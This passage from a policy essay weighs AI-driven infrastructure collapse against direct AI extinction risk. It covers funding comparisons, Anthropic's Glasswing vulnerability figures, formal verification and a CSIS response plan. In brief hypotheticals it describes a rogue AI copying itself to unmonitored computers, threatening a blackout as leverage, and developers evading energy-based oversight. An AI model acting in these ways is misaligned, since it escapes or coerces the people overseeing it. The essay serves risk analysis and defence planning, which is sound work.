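Collapse therefore has to be more than 1/*q* times as likely as direct extinction. That is more than 100 times as likely if *q* is 1%, and more than 10 times if *q* is 10%.

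On the range given earlier, a collapse has at most about a 1% chance of causing extinction within a generation, so someone who cares only about extinction should use a threshold of at least 100. Counting every kind of permanent loss raises *q* to between 1% and 10% and lowers the threshold to between 10 and 100. But permanent disempowerment by AI is also a permanent loss, so its probability must then be added to that of direct extinction on the right-hand side.

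The threshold is much lower for someone who counts only deaths in this generation. If a collapse would kill half of humanity, it has to be only twice as likely as direct extinction.

Most people's values lie in between. Let *W* be the value a person puts on all future generations, as a multiple of the value of everyone now alive. The loss from extinction is then 1 + *W*, and the average loss from a collapse that kills half of humanity is 0.5 + *qW*, where *q* now covers every permanent loss. Collapse is the greater danger if it is more than (1 + *W*) / (0.5 + *qW*) times as likely as direct extinction.

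| Value of future generations (*W*) | Threshold if *q* is 1% | Threshold if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 18 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 67 | 9.6 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 |

Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which danger is greater. If both think collapse is five times as likely as direct extinction, the one who values the future as much as the present will worry more about collapse, and the one who values the future ten times as much as the present will worry more about direct extinction.

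### Which inputs change the answer

The first row of the table below uses invented figures: a 2% chance of collapse and a 0.5% chance of direct extinction over a decade. A collapse would kill half of 8 billion people and have a 5% chance of becoming permanent. Each later row changes one of these figures.

| Case | Expected deaths: infrastructure / direct | Existential risk: infrastructure / direct |
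|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 80 million / 40 million | 0.1% / 0.5% |
| A collapse kills 10% of people | 16 million / 40 million | 0.1% / 0.5% |
| A collapse has a 10% chance of becoming permanent | 80 million / 40 million | 0.2% / 0.5% |
| Collapse has a 0.2% chance | 8 million / 40 million | 0.01% / 0.5% |
| Direct extinction has a 5% chance | 80 million / 400 million | 0.1% / 5% |
| Direct extinction has a 0.05% chance | 80 million / 4 million | 0.1% / 0.05% |

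With the starting figures, the infrastructure route carries more expected deaths than direct extinction but less existential risk. The comparison of deaths reverses easily because it depends on how many people a collapse would kill as well as on both probabilities. The comparison of existential risk reverses only when direct extinction becomes ten times less likely. Doubling the chance of permanent loss doesn't reverse it, because collapse is only four times as likely as direct extinction in these figures and would have to be more than ten times as likely even at the highest value of *q*.

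Better research on recovery would therefore settle the long-term comparison only for people who already think collapse is between 10 and 100 times as likely as direct extinction. The probabilities of the two events matter more than *q* and are much less certain.

In the 2022 tournament, the experts thought a catastrophe without extinction was about 3 times as likely as extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters thought it was about 4.6 times as likely. These ratios are too low to support the long-term version of the claim, even if failed infrastructure caused all of those catastrophes. For the period to 2030, the ratios were about 17 for the experts and 99 for the superforecasters, which could be high enough, but a catastrophe is less likely than a full collapse to cause permanent loss.

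### What a dollar buys

The 2021 study by Denkenberger and colleagues is the fullest direct comparison of spending on AI safety research with spending on preparing people to live through a loss of industry. Such preparation would mean installing backup radios, writing and testing instructions for farming by hand, and getting governments to plan who should move where. It reduces deaths and the chance that the damage becomes permanent, but it doesn't prevent the blackout.

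They built two models. Most of the inputs for the first came from Denkenberger and a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference. Anders Sandberg, a co-author at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the inputs for the second. Each input is a range, and the computer draws values from the ranges 32,000 times to get a spread of results. The models express losses as a percentage of the long-term future's value because that value is hard to put in dollars.

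| Average input | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry worldwide | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's future lost if that happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |

Multiplying the last four rows gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The first model's averages imply that spending $30 million saves about 0.5% of the long-term future, while the second's imply that spending $50 million saves about 0.004%. Most of that gap comes from the models' different estimates of the share of the loss that preparation would prevent. This calculation leaves out disasters that disable only a tenth of the world's industry, which both models include.

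Denkenberger and colleagues also assume that returns are logarithmic, so the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Less than $100,000 had gone directly into this kind of preparation by 2021, while they expected AI safety to receive $3 billion in total. This gives preparation a big advantage at first, because its cheapest and most useful work had not yet been done.

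| Dollar spent on preparation | First model: value relative to AI safety | First model: confidence that preparation is better | Second model: value relative to AI safety | Second model: confidence that preparation is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one in 2021 | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| The average one | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The last one ($30 million or $50 million) | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

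In the last row, preparation has about an even chance of being the better choice under the second model, but on average it is worth only a twentieth as much as AI safety research. Both can be true because the value of AI safety research is so uncertain. Suppose one project is certain to yield 1 unit of benefit, and another has an even chance of yielding 40 or nothing. Each has a 50% chance of beating the other, but the second yields 20 on average. A funder who wants the greatest expected benefit should go by the averages, and on Sandberg's inputs would stop funding preparation well before the 50 millionth dollar.

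#### How far to trust it

The result for the next dollar in 2021 was fairly robust. To make AI safety the better choice, Denkenberger and colleagues had to set four inputs in the second model, or seven in the first, to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at the same time. That test doesn't apply to the last dollar, where the second model's averages already favour AI safety.

The poll is the weakest input. The respondents had just listened to a presentation on the subject, and they chose from broad ranges. Half chose "10% to 100%", which the researchers recorded as 30%. The average answer was a loss of 16% of humanity's future, higher than the 1% to 10% that the evidence on recovery supports. All four authors have worked on preparing for the loss of industry, though two have also published on AI safety. They accept that errors in the models themselves would lower the confidence figures.

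AI has also changed since 2021, which affects the result in both directions. If total spending on AI safety reached $30 billion instead of $3 billion, logarithmic returns would make another dollar there worth a tenth as much. But if superintelligence arrives within five years and settles humanity's future either way, radios that would have been useful for 20 years would be useful for only five, reducing the benefit in the second model to a quarter. AI models that are good at hacking make a loss of industry more likely, but the same progress also brings the direct route to extinction closer. Nobody has rerun the comparison with all of these changes.

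The study covers losses of industry from any cause, so it is much stronger evidence for preparing for a collapse than for the claim that AI is likely to cause one. This helps funders, because the same radio would be useful whatever cut the power.

Logarithmic returns also give a rule for dividing a budget. If doubling the money for preparation would do a hundredth as much good as doubling the money for AI safety, preparation should get a hundredth as much money. For every $3 billion spent on AI safety, preparation would get $30 million, the whole cost of the programme in the first model.

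### What each view would fund

| Work | What it improves | Who would rank it highest | Does it help against the direct route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls, trained staff and changed passwords | Operators end outages within hours | People concerned with likelihood | A little |
| Hardening the grid | Fewer long blackouts | People concerned with likelihood | Hardly |
| Spare transformers and other parts | Shorter blackouts | People concerned with likelihood or deaths | No |
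| Backup radio and resilient food | Fewer deaths and a better chance of recovery | People concerned with deaths | Only if people survive |
| Faster patching and verified software | Fewer break-ins by people or AI | Useful on every view | Yes |
| Alignment research | AI systems that don't try to take over | People concerned with the long term | Yes |
| Limits on AI development | More time to prepare for either route | People concerned with the long term | Yes |

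Grid hardening costs far more than the other infrastructure work. According to Denkenberger and colleagues, protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion, and protecting every country's grid about $100 billion. Protection against hackers would cost extra. A shield against solar storms doesn't stop a hacker from opening breakers, so a funder worried mainly about AI should check what a hardening programme covers. Keeping enough staff who can close breakers by hand is probably cheaper, and closing them by hand has already ended blackouts.

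Their backup radio system would cost about $5 million, and hardening the American grid would cost about 4,000 times as much. Ten large stations could send and receive across oceans, and 4,000 smaller receivers, each with its own power supply, could print out instructions. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without a vehicle. The first message would tell people that a plan exists, and later ones would explain how to make water safe, build wood stoves and turn a car into a cart.

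Each receiver would have to serve about 1.6 million people, so people would still need to copy the instructions and carry them from village to village. The system would also need a good plan to broadcast. The researchers estimate that government planning for this sort of disaster would cost $1 million to $30 million, and they want to test the instructions on people with no training. They leave out the world's amateur radio operators, who may have 1.5 million stations able to use long-distance frequencies. Many of those stations would still work after a cyberattack as long as their owners had power. Storing several years' food would cost too much to compete with these measures, and buying that much grain would make today's hunger worse.

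### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Better software security is the clearest example of work that reduces both dangers. A flaw in a widely used program can let a hostile state into a power company's network, or help an AI system copy itself to computers that nobody is monitoring.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. According to CSIS, it offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government. Anthropic (2026) also runs a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which many commercial products contain.

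| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by AI, mostly still unchecked | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. Anthropic says human checking is the slowest step. The company and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had time to report.

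Some critics put the number of fixes much lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, just 15 more than two months earlier, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure. That count comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which lists fewer fixes than the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. The dashboard's total rose by 208 in about eight weeks, while the models added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the flaws already reported to them.

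Neither count includes everything. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because the ledger omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual. Large companies with paid security teams seem to be keeping up better than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

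The number of unpatched flaws also overstates the danger, because many of them matter little. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. VulnCheck knows of attackers using just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. However, the firm sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits when customers think most findings are unimportant. The small number of known attacks is also weak evidence about unpublished flaws, many of which an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could find independently.

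Paying people to check and repair flaws would now probably do more good than paying for a wider search. They could start with software that runs machinery. The dashboard already lists a flaw in open62541, a program that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. Anthropic warns that even after a patch is written, it may not be widely installed. A waterworks may have to stop its pumps to update a controller, and no patch will help a plant that still uses a factory-set password.

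### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification could prevent some software flaws instead of leaving engineers to repair them one at a time. Engineers specify a property a program should have, such as never overwriting the wrong part of memory, and produce a mathematical proof that the program has it, which a computer can check. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

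Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate such proofs, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. Galois does this kind of work commercially, and its conclusion goes well beyond the results so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover particular entry points in each library, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits, the program can't crash. But a proof guarantees only the property someone chose to prove, and a program that never crashes can still accept commands from an intruder who has the password.

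*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines is a fairly safe bet for funders, provided there is a concrete plan to get people to adopt the verified version. It also recommends other measures that can protect larger programs sooner. This is good advice for infrastructure, where equipment often stays in use for decades and verified software helps only if utilities install it.

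### Other work that serves both

A country that can manage without the internet for a few weeks is safer from hackers and better able to fight a rogue AI. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop one. A government would hesitate to shut down even part of the internet if hospitals and food deliveries would fail within days. With manual controls, local generators and a backup radio network, it could act sooner, and fewer of its people would die. An AI that threatened a blackout would also have less to bargain with.

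Electricity might also help with oversight. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that controls on AI companies, cloud services and chips can each fail, and that energy controls would tend to fail in different ways. A company can smuggle chips, but it is harder to hide a data centre that needs a large grid connection. A developer could still get around energy controls by generating its own power or spreading the work over many small sites. Grid companies need much of the information that oversight would require, including where the largest data centres are and how they behave during a fault, as the sudden disconnection of data centres in Virginia showed in 2024. If regulators wanted to switch off large data centres, they would have to do it in stages to avoid risking a blackout.

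Safeguards on released models, early access for defenders, and the mapping and stress tests proposed in the Carnegie study also work against both routes. Limits on development would allow more time for all of this work.

Some measures help with one route while making the other worse. A utility that hands its defences to an AI may keep out more hackers but lose the staff who could run the plant by hand. Training models to find security flaws for defenders also gives them skills a rogue system would need. Strict limits on AI development could delay tools that would help volunteers clear the backlog of patches. Funders should check all projects against both routes, even those labelled "AI security".

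### A plan for the first days of an attack

CSIS has published a practical example, a plan by Andrew Faulhaber for surviving a large AI cyberattack on the United States. It recommends five things:

- Make government agencies and the military able to work together.
- Expand the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, an informal forum of agencies that meets in a national cyber emergency.
- Keep information moving between the federal government, companies, and state, local and tribal governments.
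- Share intelligence about attacks in real time, including with foreign partners.
- Encourage companies to build AI that detects and repairs intrusions.

Faulhaber's best point is that CISA coordinates the national response to a cyberattack but has no clear power to give other agencies orders. This gap would matter most in the worst emergencies, because an attack on several sectors at once would probably damage the networks officials normally use to consult one another. Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and local governments would sit together, with one organisation clearly in charge.

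An operations centre costs little compared with hardening a grid, and it addresses a real weakness. In a blackout across several states, somebody has to decide whether the last diesel goes to a hospital, a waterworks or a telephone exchange. But private companies own most American infrastructure and usually don't have to cooperate. Faulhaber wants to persuade them beforehand with joint exercises, funding and free intelligence. This is sensible, but some existing intelligence-sharing centres have had their funding cut and now charge members a fee, which small utilities like those attacked in July 2026 are the least likely to pay.

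Sharing also carries a risk that the plan discusses only briefly. CSIS notes that other networks stay exposed when Anthropic keeps the flaws it finds secret, but publishing them before anyone has written a patch would help attackers too. As a partial solution, Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint for flaws that it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but it can later prove that the company knew of it. Most of the possible flaws its models have found don't have a fingerprint yet.

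The plan covers the "initial days" of an attack and aims to buy time. It therefore suits someone concerned with the likelihood version of the claim, who worries mainly about a week-long blackout. It doesn't cover food, spare transformers or how to reach people when the telephones have been dead for a month, and it relies on a government that still functions. It would be useful in a longer outage if it added a radio link between the operations centre and each state, a list of pumps and grain depots with generators, and an agreed order for sharing out fuel. Those additions would probably cost less than the centre itself. The centre could also help against a rogue AI, because tracing and disconnecting hijacked computers would require the same agencies and companies.

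### Whether resilience is pointless if everyone dies

Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the non-profit Evitable, would reject much of this spending. Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every field within roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks that human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction should come before everything else, because no other kind of resilience matters if humanity goes extinct. Krueger's main demand is an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and Krueger thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

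The objection holds for futures in which everyone dies, but a funder doesn't know which future will happen. If extinction has a 60% chance whatever anyone does about infrastructure, resilience keeps about 40% of its value. At a 3% chance, it keeps 97%. Even on Krueger's forecast, a cheap project that would prevent a lot of harm could still be worth funding.

Krueger's argument is stronger when two projects compete for the same dollar. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, and that money can make a ban more likely, should probably spend the next dollar on the ban. But much of the work on infrastructure doesn't compete with the ban for money or people. A water company pays its operators out of its customers' bills, and the people who could fix its pumps aren't the people who would negotiate a treaty.

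A ban would also need working infrastructure. Inspectors have to travel, governments have to talk to one another, and each has to believe that the others are complying. A large blackout that one nuclear power blamed on another would make such an agreement much harder to reach.

Short timelines change which resilience projects are worth starting. If Krueger's five-year timeline is right, a transformer ordered now might take two of those years to arrive, and a programme to rebuild a national grid would barely have begun by the end of it. But a utility can change its passwords today and practise running its pumps by hand this month.
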